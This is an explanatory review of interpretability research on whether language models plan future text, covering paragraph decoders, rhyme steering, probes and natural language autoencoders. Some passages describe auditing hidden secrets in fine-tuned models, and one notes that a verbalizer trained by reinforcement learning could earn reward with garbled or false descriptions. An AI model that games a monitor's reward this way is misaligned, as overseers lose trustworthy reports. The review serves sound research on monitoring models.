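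Some of the decoded outlines are odd. For a text about student loans, the outline begins with spending on "1st Grade School" and ends by repeating "Increased Expenditure" line after line. For a text about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species of small stature, the outline describes the discovery of small dinosaurs and then mentions a "5th-century dinosaur". The outline for a text on waterfowl is much better and gets the birds and region right.

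Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model either doesn't plan at this scale or doesn't encode the plan in a linearly readable form. The low scores could also come from SONAR, which was trained on sentences, and a numbered list of clipped phrases is very different from a sentence. To separate these explanations, one could encode and decode the real outlines with SONAR, as in the round trip for paragraphs. If those also came back garbled, the low scores would be weak evidence about Llama.

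### What five tokens are worth

The paper's abstract sums up the results as information equivalent to "5+ tokens of future context". The phrase means only that the decoded text scores about as well as the cheat-5 baseline.

The "5+" claim depends on the trained decoder, whose lead over the five-token baseline is sometimes tiny. On BLEURT, another automatic measure of similarity in meaning, it scores 0.404 and the baseline 0.396. The Continuation version scores below the baseline on cosine similarity (0.43 against 0.50), minimal detail (52% against 55%) and moderate detail (15% against 17%).

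The number of revealed tokens that the TAE version matches depends just as much on the measure. It scores higher than ten revealed tokens on subject (76% against 51%), but far lower than five on moderate detail (3% against 17%).

Some tokens also reveal more than others. In another of the paper's examples, the original and the Continuation output both open with "In conclusion, the concept of", but then one discusses meritocracy and the other nothingness. The first five tokens would have revealed almost nothing about that paragraph, whereas in the 2024 experiment the first two often named the topic. The same activations could therefore be as informative as two tokens in one style of writing and ten in another.

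Embedding models are biased towards opening words, which probably inflates the baseline's similarity score and so works in the claim's favour. Even so, it would be more accurate to say that TAE recovers the subject better than the baseline does with ten tokens, but recovers the facts worse than the baseline does with five.

### A predictor that sees only the text

More fundamentally, none of these baselines shows how much the decoder gains from the activations. The empty prompt and cheat-k baselines don't include the preceding text, and even a modest predictor could use that text to guess a good deal about the next paragraph.

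Regeneration uses all of Llama as well as the preceding text. In principle, a predictor given the text can always do at least as well as one given the activations. Llama computes its activations deterministically from the preceding text, so they can't contain information about the next paragraph that the text lacks. The experiment needs a control that predicts from the text alone and is about as simple as the TAE decoder.

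The closest existing experiment is in *Using Base LCMs to Monitor LLMs*, an unreviewed draft for the forum LessWrong. One of its stated aims is to test how well a method can predict a model's output without access to its activations. It uses the Large Concept Model, an architecture from Barrault and colleagues that works on SONAR vectors instead of tokens. The model takes one vector for the prompt and one for each paragraph so far, and outputs a vector for the next paragraph.

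The experimenters trained several versions on 998,000 documents of up to 19 paragraphs each, generated by Llama 3.2 3B. An efficient version, using only the prompt, reached an average cosine similarity of 0.53 over all the paragraphs that followed. The best version scored 0.54, and one 48 times smaller did almost as well.

It is tempting to set 0.53 beside the TAE decoder's 0.55 and conclude that the activations add next to nothing. The numbers don't support that, for several reasons:

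- **Different similarity measures.** The 0.53 compares SONAR vectors, while the 0.55 comes from Qwen3. The choice matters: with another embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, the TAE score falls from 0.55 to 0.51 and the Continuation score from 0.43 to 0.33.
- **Different targets.** The 0.53 is an average over paragraphs up to 19 steps ahead, whereas the ParaScopes predict only the next one. For the first paragraph after the prompt, the concept model reached 0.78, but that paragraph is often just a title that the prompt specifies.
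- **Different data.** Llama wrote the concept model's documents at temperature 0 and the ParaScope documents at 0.3. The concept model also had 998,000 whole documents to learn from, compared with 100,000 paragraphs for the linear map.

Some of these differences favour the concept model and others favour the ParaScopes, so it isn't clear which would do better in a fair comparison. The draft also calls for some caution because, in one of its examples, the prompt asks for an article about climate change, but the supposedly true fifth paragraph is about the schism between the Eastern and Western churches. At least one text is misplaced, either in the examples or in the data.

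This is also not a strong text-only predictor. The experimenters used the simplest variant, Base-LCM, which minimises squared error and so has the same averaging problem as the linear map. *Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper*, a forum summary, says that this variant "does not work well". Yet it generally scored higher than continuations sampled at temperature 1 from Llama 3.2 3B, the model that had written the documents. This result fits the toy example, in which a blurred average has a higher mean similarity than a definite guess, and is a reason to be cautious about the TAE decoder's lead over the Continuation version on the same kind of measure.

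The experiment still shows that a predictor can do well on documents like these using text alone. A score of 0.55 is therefore weak evidence that the activations encode anything about the next paragraph beyond the subject of the document.

An easy control would be to train the same kind of linear map on the same 100,000 paragraph breaks, with the SONAR vectors of the prompt and the previous paragraph as input instead of Llama's activations. If this map also reached 0.55 on Qwen3, the TAE decoder might be using only a summary of the document so far. If it scored clearly lower, the activations at the break token would contain information that Llama had already computed about the next paragraph, for example that the introduction is over and a list of causes comes next.

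Pochinkov and colleagues could also compare each decoded paragraph with the other paragraphs of the same document, which would take even less compute because it needs no training. If the decoded paragraph resembles the others as closely as it resembles the true next paragraph, the decoder has recovered only the document's topic.

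## Where and when the information appears, and whether the model uses it

Decoded text can show that the activations at a paragraph break hold some information about the next paragraph, but not which layers hold it, when it appeared, or whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers have swapped activations layer by layer, decoded from neighbouring tokens, and edited activations to see whether the generated text changes.

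### Mixing the layers of two runs

In the ParaScopes paper, Pochinkov and colleagues used a method they call layer scrubbing to find out which layers of the paragraph break matter. They gave a model two prompts that differed only in the second topic. Both asked for 50 words about cleaning a house, then 50 words about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. The procedure has four steps:

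1. Save the activations of the paragraph break token at every layer, once from the kidney run and once from the truck run.
2. Choose a layer K and build a mixed set, with layers 1 to K from one run and all higher layers from the other.
3. Paste the mixed set into an empty prompt, as in the transplant, and let the model write.
4. Measure how similar the new texts are to each original second paragraph. Then repeat for every K, and with the two runs swapped.

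Increasing K by one switches one more layer's activation from trucks to kidney disease. If the text then moves towards kidney disease, that layer's activation affects what the model writes.

Up to layer 25 of 42, the switches changed the cosine similarity by less than 0.05. Between layers 25 and 35, the changes were 0.15 to 0.25. The output layer produced a final change of about 0.1, which Pochinkov and colleagues attribute to its direct effect on the first token. They conclude that the layers 60% to 80% of the way through the model matter most for the next paragraph. The changes were probably measured over groups of layers, because ten separate changes of at least 0.15 would add up to at least 1.5, more than the similarity to one text could plausibly move. The paper doesn't name the model, but Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and Llama 3.2 3B has 28.

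This test finds the layers where attention copies the topic from the break to later tokens, but the topic may have reached the break at an earlier layer. Because the higher layers at the break come from the other run, an activation pasted at a low layer can affect the text only if later tokens attend to the break at that layer. The results would look the same if the topic were already present at layer 15 but attention copied it to later tokens only from layer 25 onwards. The test also covers only one pair of topics, and the comparison used the best-matching of 64 outputs, so it measures what the activations make possible more than what the model usually writes.

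### The topic arrives with the break

In a second experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues tested when the information appears. They used Gemma 2 9B because its tokenizer keeps the full stop and the double newline as separate tokens, whereas Llama 3's merges them into one. They saved activations from every token within ten positions of the paragraph break, ran the transplant on each, and generated 64 continuations per position.

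In one example, the first paragraph was about blockchain and the second about ancient Mayan architecture. Texts decoded from tokens before the break had a similarity of 0.45–0.55 with the blockchain paragraph and 0.05–0.15 with the architecture paragraph. At the break, similarity was 0.20–0.30 for blockchain and 0.50–0.60 for architecture. Across 20 topic pairs, average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

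The high score after the break is unsurprising, since by then the model has written some of the second paragraph. The difference between the break and the tokens just before it is more informative. The model doesn't need information about Mayan architecture at the full stop, where it only has to output a paragraph break. It first needs that information at the break, where it has to output the first word of the new paragraph, and this is also where the topic becomes decodable. Pochinkov and colleagues call this behaviour myopic and describe the plan as formed just in time.

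The low scores before the break are weaker evidence that the second topic is absent there. In the transplant, the model continues from the saved activation, and from the middle of a blockchain paragraph it would naturally write more about blockchain. The activation could therefore contain a faint trace of the second topic that doesn't appear in the text. A probe trained to recognise the second topic would be a more sensitive test.

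Pochinkov and colleagues then tested whether the paragraph break itself makes the topic appear. They replaced one token near the transition with a paragraph break and decoded from that position. The table compares the results with those from the unaltered texts.

| Position | Similarity to the second paragraph, text unaltered | Similarity with a break in that position |
|---|---|---|
| Before the real break | 0.12 (average) | 0.45 (five tokens early) |
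| At the real break | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| After the real break | 0.65 (average) | 0.31 (five tokens late) |

At the real break, the replacement changes nothing, so the two scores in the middle row should agree. They differ by 0.14, and the paper doesn't explain why. The other two differences are much larger, at 0.33 and 0.34, so they are probably real.

The simplest explanation is that a paragraph break, even one that comes five tokens early, triggers attention to copy the next topic from the prompt. This would also explain why a late break lowers the similarity. A break five tokens into the second paragraph suggests that the paragraph is over, and the prompt has no third topic to copy.

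Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that a break can cause the model to form a plan in certain cases but doesn't generally do so, and the effect varied a lot from token to token. A break in the middle of a sentence is also a strange input and could disrupt the model in other ways. Asking for three paragraphs on three topics would help separate these explanations, because if breaks trigger retrieval, a break early in the second paragraph should bring up the third topic.

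### Prepared in advance or already useful

The timing results are relevant to Wu, Morris and Levine's distinction between pre-caching, where the model prepares information for later tokens, and breadcrumbs, where information it computes to predict the next token also helps with later ones.

Pre-caching is possible because of how models learn. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total prediction error over all positions in a text. The computation at position i affects the error at that position, ℓ_i, and also the errors at later positions, which can attend to it. The training signal for that computation is therefore a sum of gradients, which give the direction in which to adjust it:

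∇ℓ_i + ∇ℓ_(i+1) + … + ∇ℓ_n

The first term rewards a good prediction of the next token. The others reward any computation at position i that helps predict later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues trained models without these other terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use information left over from earlier tokens, but its training doesn't reward preparing information for later ones. The difference in error between a myopic and an ordinary model measures how much pre-caching helps.

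They first checked that models can learn to pre-cache, using an artificial task in which a model does well only if it computes certain values before it needs them. Even when only about one answer in a hundred depended on those values, the ordinary model had an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

On ordinary English, by contrast, a small GPT-2 model had an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could see only the current token had 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text (calculated here from the published errors). Pre-caching increased with model size up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. But the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so these experiments can't show whether a model prepares a paragraph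 in advance.

If the breadcrumbs explanation is right, the topic in the paragraph experiments should appear at the break, where the model needs it to predict the first word, and the break should contain little about later sentences beyond what the topic implies. If the model is pre-caching, there should be traces of the topic before the break, or details at the break that the first word doesn't require. The timing results fit breadcrumbs better. Continuation ParaScope sometimes recovers specific details, which could be pre-cached but could also follow from the topic and the opening words.

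However, a model gains little from pre-caching on these prompts, because it can look up the second topic whenever it needs it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that how much information activations hold about future tokens depends heavily on the task. For models trained on an artificial grammar, this information faded steadily with distance. On a path-finding task, where it helps to work backwards from the goal, the activations held a comparatively large amount of information about distant tokens.

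### Rhymes, where the plan is one word

Planning ahead is more useful when a model writes a rhyming couplet, because the second line has to end in a particular sound and the words before the rhyme have to lead up to it. Researchers also know to look for a single word.

The best-known example comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the newline between the two lines, they found components of the activation that seemed to represent "rabbit". When they suppressed these components, the model ended the line with other rhymes much more often, and the earlier words changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a component for "green", the model ended the line with that word, although it doesn't rhyme. *What's the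 plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends this work.

This is stronger evidence of planning than successful decoding is, because removing the planned word changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. But the evidence came from a few examples and one closed model, so Maar and colleagues looked for a simpler test they could run on many models.

They used steering, which adds a vector to an activation while the model runs. To steer from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they averaged the activations at the same position over many first lines of each type and took the difference:

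s = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

They added this vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten groups of rhyming words.

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but this alone is weak evidence of a plan. The model has to rhyme with that word, so the vector may just change the model's record of it. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond the same way.

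Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme. They gave a model the second lines it had written, without the first lines or the final words, and had it fill in the endings. The model could then infer the intended rhyme only from the rest of the second line. All 23 models chose a word from the right rhyme group more often than chance. After steering, the middle of the line led towards the new rhyme about as well. For example, Gemma 2 9B originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

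Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters. But on the same carrot prompt, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found no evidence of planning in Gemma-2-2B, which ended its line with "a crunchy habit". Suppressing the model's "habit" components didn't change the earlier words, so the paper suggests that local cues select the rhyme late. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering could change the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but found no strong sign that the models prepared for it in the words in between. The findings conflict less than the conclusions do, because a slight tendency to prepare for the rhyme is enough to beat chance over thousands of lines, but a test on one couplet could easily miss it.

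### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

Steering at the newline is closer to the paragraph experiments, because a newline has no sound of its own and any information about the rhyme must have come from elsewhere. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Pochinkov and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B for the 2024 transplant and the timing test. The failure of newline patching in other models of similar size is therefore weak evidence against planning at the paragraph break in Gemma 2 9B.

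Maar and colleagues also traced how the rhyme information travels in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. In four couplets, patching only these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the choice of the next word. Both layers are in the range that mattered most in the layer scrubbing experiment. If that experiment also used Gemma 2 9B, the model may pass on topic and rhyme information at a similar depth.

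Ma and Rui compared what probes can decode at the newline in a couplet with what the model uses. They first trained probes on ordinary text, where predicting the token eight positions ahead worked no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, yet probes at the newline predicted it far better than that baseline. They could decode the rhyming word in all three model families they tested (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), and the signal at the newline became more distinct in larger models.

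Only Gemma-3-27B clearly relied on information at the newline. In that model, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme at lower layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62, just as patching the newline began to change the rhyme. In the other models, the last word kept its influence throughout. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large and showed no such shift.

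Ma and Rui suggest that the rhyme might be decodable at the newline, even if the model doesn't use it there, because the newline may attend strongly to the last word and so collect information about its sound. Their patching test doesn't completely rule out a minor role for this information, however, because the last word stays intact and competes with the patch.

A decoder that reads a topic from a paragraph break might be reading the same kind of unused copy. The transplant can't rule this out, because its empty prompt gives the model no other source for the topic. A success shows that the model can use the information at the break, but not that it normally does.

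### Rewriting a plan in words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet, using Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder can turn an activation into a text description and a description back into an activation, so the researchers could change the model's plan by editing the description.

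The description of the activation at the newline repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then converted both versions back into activations. The difference between the two, Δ, gave them a direction in which to steer. They added it to the real activation h at the newline:

h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

Here α sets the strength of the edit relative to the length of h. With a strong enough edit, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

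The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so a successful edit made the model break the rhyme. This shows that the content of the newline activation can override a strong constraint from the first line, but not that the model had a full plan for the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the edit didn't produce a fully coherent alternative. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, may matter most at a different layer, or may be partly lost when words are converted to an activation.

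Even a perfect edit of this kind would change only one word and the few words leading up to it, so it would provide little evidence about whether a model can plan the content of a paragraph.

### Predictions about a whole answer

Other researchers have looked much further ahead by predicting simple properties of the text instead of its wording. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on a model's activations after it had read the prompt but before it had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the answer:

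| What the probe predicted | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Follow an instruction |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem |
| Which of four animals would appear | Write a story |
| Which of five options it would choose | Explain its reasoning, then answer |
| Whether its answer would be correct | Answer a difficult multiple-choice question |
| Whether its verdict would match the facts | Discuss a claim, then agree or disagree |

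Across eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the predictions of length and reasoning steps correlated with the real values, and predictions of the other four properties were better than random guessing. The probes also worked on new datasets for the same task, but less accurately. In this sense, the activations contain information about the whole answer.

The prompt alone could explain much of this success. Harder maths problems usually take more steps, and a model is more likely to get a hard question wrong. A probe could therefore beat random guessing at predicting the number of steps or the chance of an error by using a representation of the question's difficulty, even if the model had planned nothing.

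The animal is the most interesting case because the model has some freedom in choosing it. In Hanna and Ameisen's similar experiment with stories, a probe could predict the animal, but patching rarely changed it.

Dong and colleagues also tracked two of the properties, the choice of animal and the correctness of the answer, as the model wrote. The probes' accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local details, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. The drop may instead come from the probes, which the researchers trained on activations from the end of the prompt. The model may represent the same information differently in the middle of a sentence.

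The longest look-ahead comes from coding agents, language models that edit software over many steps and test the results. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 runs from two open models, with a median of 52 steps per run. At each step, they trained linear probes to predict four things about the program: whether the code could be parsed or compiled, whether it passed all the tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it had broken something that used to work.

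They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance. For the program as it currently stood, the best probes reached about 0.83. They then trained separate probes to predict the state of the program up to 50 steps later. For one of the models, Laguna-XS.2, the approximate scores for passing all the tests were:

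| Steps ahead | First benchmark (SWE-Bench-Verified) | Second benchmark (SWE-Bench-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent programs they haven't written yet, up to roughly 25 steps in advance. The results support a weaker claim, that activations help predict whether a later version of the program will work. The probes don't recover any of the future code.

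The program may also change very little over those 25 steps, because the agents made a median of only two edits per run and each version keeps its label until the next edit. The program 25 steps later must often be the same as the current one, so a probe that detects only the current state would still score above chance. Task difficulty could have a similar effect, because an agent on an easy task is more likely to have a working program at any later point. This might explain why the scores level off instead of falling to 0.5.

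Silva and colleagues could test for real look-ahead by scoring the probes only on cases where the agent edits the program in between and the label changes. They could also compare the probes with a predictor given the task and the current test results but not the activations. They acknowledge that their results don't show that the agent uses the information either. The causal test would be to steer along a probe's direction and measure the effect on the next edit, which they leave to future work.

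## Models trained to describe an activation in words

Silva and colleagues' probes each predicted one property that the researchers had chosen in advance. The ParaScopes don't require researchers to choose a property, but their output is always a paragraph the model might write. They therefore can't show content that the model uses but never outputs, such as "Texas" in the Dallas prompt.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation and describes it in words. In principle, the description can cover anything, including things the researchers hadn't thought to look for. But nobody knows the correct description of an activation to use as training data, so each method needs a substitute.

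### From no training to questions with known answers

The simplest approach requires no training. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) inserts an activation into a prompt that instructs a language model to describe it. The Continuation ParaScope is similar, but its prompt contains no instruction. However, a model that hasn't been trained for this task has never processed a mid-layer activation in place of a word, and it can fall back on familiar word associations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that these associations can override the information in the inserted activation.

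Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the verbalizer on questions whose answers the researchers already know. They know the answers because an instruction in the conversation fixes some property of the assistant's replies, and the question asks about that property. In an example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, the user has asked for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives an activation from this conversation and is asked how the assistant engages the user. The target answer is that the assistant presents such paradoxes.

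Karvonen and colleagues (2025) called such models activation oracles. In *Activation Oracles*, they widened the training mix by adding classification questions and a task in which the oracle predicts the text around an activation, and each addition improved the results. The oracles could also recover information that a model had learned through fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), even when that information didn't appear in the input and the oracle had never trained on a fine-tuned model's activations. In one demonstration from Anthropic, the target model plays the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle names the word.

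The two methods also insert activations differently. LatentQA replaces the vector at a placeholder token with the saved activation. An activation oracle keeps the existing vector h and adds the saved activation v, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + (|h| / |v|) v

As the blog post *Activation Oracles: simply explained* points out, this rescaling gives activations from different layers or models a consistent size.

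Both methods can train only on properties for which someone knows the answer. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the target model represents the user as a Russian speaker could say yes because the question makes it sound likely. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also found vague answers and confident errors in the public versions, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* reduced these only modestly with better training data.

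PastLens needs no labelled data. The model receives an activation from ordinary text and learns to reproduce the tokens that led up to it, with the number of tokens chosen at random between 1 and 50. Any collection of text provides millions of examples. But the target contains only text that the model producing the activation has read, so the training doesn't reward describing what that model has inferred from the text. Researchers mostly use PastLens to get a model used to reading activations before they train it to answer questions.

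### A description good enough to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judge a description by how well a second model can rebuild the original activation from it alone. They changed the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" by editing such descriptions.

The first model, the verbalizer, has the same architecture as the target model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation of a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description in four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target that stops at layer l, the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt and computes its own activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that this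 activation represents the state of a model that has just read a description. A learned affine map therefore converts it into a prediction of the original activation by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a constant.

Training aims to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one:

L = E[ |h − AR(z)|² ]

Here z is the description that the verbalizer writes for h, AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor rebuilds from it, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

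FVE = 1 − L / E[ |h − h̄|² ]

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation h̄. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect.

Suppose there were only two activations, one from a recipe and one from an article about bridges, and each had only two numbers. The average of the two activations is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared distance of 0.5 from each.

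| Activation | Invented description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A cake recipe, partway through the steps | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | A factual article | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 |

The mean error is 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24 / 0.5 = 0.52. Calculated separately, the FVE would be 0.84 for the recipe and only 0.20 for the vague description of the bridge article.

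FVE can also be much lower than cosine similarity. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cosine similarity), so a similarity of 0.95 means a squared error of 0.10. If the activations were so alike that always guessing their average also gave a squared error of 0.10, the FVE would be 0.

### Warm start and reinforcement learning

The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the target model. Neither can do its job at first, and the verbalizer's output is nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give them a warm start by training them on summaries. They cut off passages of text at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text so far. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

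The instructions for these summaries ask Opus for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage about Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Opus wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. Opus writes the summaries without seeing any activations, so they are guesses about what a language model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases. The style of the summaries persists through the later training. If the forecasting persists too, a forecast in an NLA's description is weak evidence that the target model planned anything.

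The second stage trains both models together. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs words instead of numbers that could be adjusted directly, so it learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. Each round has four steps:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which rebuilt the method for the open model Qwen3-8B, it writes eight.
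2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description. The reward is −|h − AR(z)|², so a smaller error gives a higher reward.
3. Training shifts the verbalizer towards the descriptions that did better than the others in the group.
4. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, with the real activation as its target.

A garbled or false description would earn as much reward as a readable, true one if the reconstructor could decode it equally well. Some early runs without a warm start did drift into garbled text. The researchers therefore added a KL penalty, which penalises the verbalizer more as its word probabilities move further from those of its starting model.

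The verbalizer cannot copy out the whole input, which would also score well, because it is limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the activations come from longer texts. It sometimes quotes parts of the text.

After this stage, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics cards. Running the verbalizer also takes a lot of compute. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), notes that it writes hundreds of tokens per activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a long transcript.

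### How much the descriptions improve

A better reconstruction is useful to a human reader only if the description also becomes more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with five tasks in which they could predict what an activation should encode, such as a user's gender or occupation when it can be inferred from the conversation. Scores improved over training for NLAs on all three models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

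Some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on the classification task, so it had nearly all of its ability before reinforcement learning began. The information may be missing from the activation or hard to put into words, and the test may be noisy. FVE is also a poor way to compare models. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout but scored best on four of the five tasks. This may reflect differences between the models, which also had different amounts of training. A language model that simply read the input would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks can show that one NLA is better than another but not that reading activations was necessary.

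A comparison with PastLens raises more doubt about the value of the second stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four points in its training and trained each version further on LatentQA's questions to make an activation oracle. They did the same with models prepared by PastLens on 16,000 to 3 million passages. Every oracle that started from an NLA beat one with no preparation, but more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the version from just after the warm start sometimes did best. The PastLens oracles were often as good and took less compute to train.

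On one task, the models prepared with 2 and 3 million PastLens passages ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for an oracle. The stronger argument for NLAs is that they can describe an activation without being asked a question.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev independently built one, called cycle-consistent activation oracles, at about the same time as the Anthropic team. Chalnev's version also pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor and uses a warm start, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty.

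Chalnev's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows how a description can pass the reconstruction test without explaining much. The paper reports that the right activation could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the verbalizer did. Chalnev took the retrieval score mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good. The description "A cake recipe, third step" might identify one activation among 1,000, because few of the others would come from recipes, but it would leave out what the model had computed at that point.

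### Reading a model after fine-tuning

An NLA is trained to describe the activations of one particular model, and developers fine-tune their models constantly. If every new version needed its own NLA, the method would rarely be affordable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between versions of a model but didn't study this carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer on four open models with publicly available NLAs. It used 20 versions of each model, each fine-tuned to play Taboo with its own secret word.

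They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread between unrelated prompts in the original model. They then compared the FVE before and after fine-tuning, without retraining the NLA:

| Model | Median shift, Taboo prompts | Change in FVE, Taboo prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
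| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

The original NLA works about as well as before for the three smaller models. Llama's NLA does much worse than before, but it started from a higher FVE and still ends up close to the level of the original Qwen model. Heavier training can change a model so much that the original NLA becomes unusable. This happened with Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code.

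The increases are harder to interpret, because an NLA shouldn't describe an altered model's activations better than those of the model it was trained on. Blasi Núñez and colleagues always divide by the variance of the original model's activations, so the FVE would rise if fine-tuning merely made the activations more uniform and easier to guess.

A more ambitious use is to describe only what fine-tuning changed. The researchers run the same prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtract one activation from the other, and give the difference to the verbalizer. NLAs are not trained on such differences, so the researchers first tested whether the verbalizer could describe the result of adding and subtracting activations. They used analogies such as "king − man + woman = queen". When they combined the activations for the three given words, the description named the fourth word in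 80–87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. The second added word ("woman") might have suggested the answer without the other two, so they also looked at the analogies where descriptions of that word alone never mentioned the answer. In those, the description of the combination still named the answer 77–82% of the time.

With the Taboo models, descriptions of the difference named the secret word for most versions, although the prompts neither mentioned the word nor asked for it. The word appeared most often at tokens before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor could find it without designing a special prompt. A few of these successes were false positives. The NLA mentioned "book" for nearly every version, including those with other secrets. Broader changes in behaviour were harder to detect than a single word. On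 models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, NLAs averaged 2.7 out of 5 for identifying the change, compared with 3.2 for activation oracles, partly because NLA descriptions focus on genre and format.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then continued the reinforcement learning on differences, using six of the Taboo versions and a bonus for naming the secret word. On seven held-out versions, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9% to 36% for Qwen. Mentions of the other versions' words mostly stayed below 2%, so the verbalizer hadn't just learned to list likely nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share that named the right word rose only from 6% to 10%.

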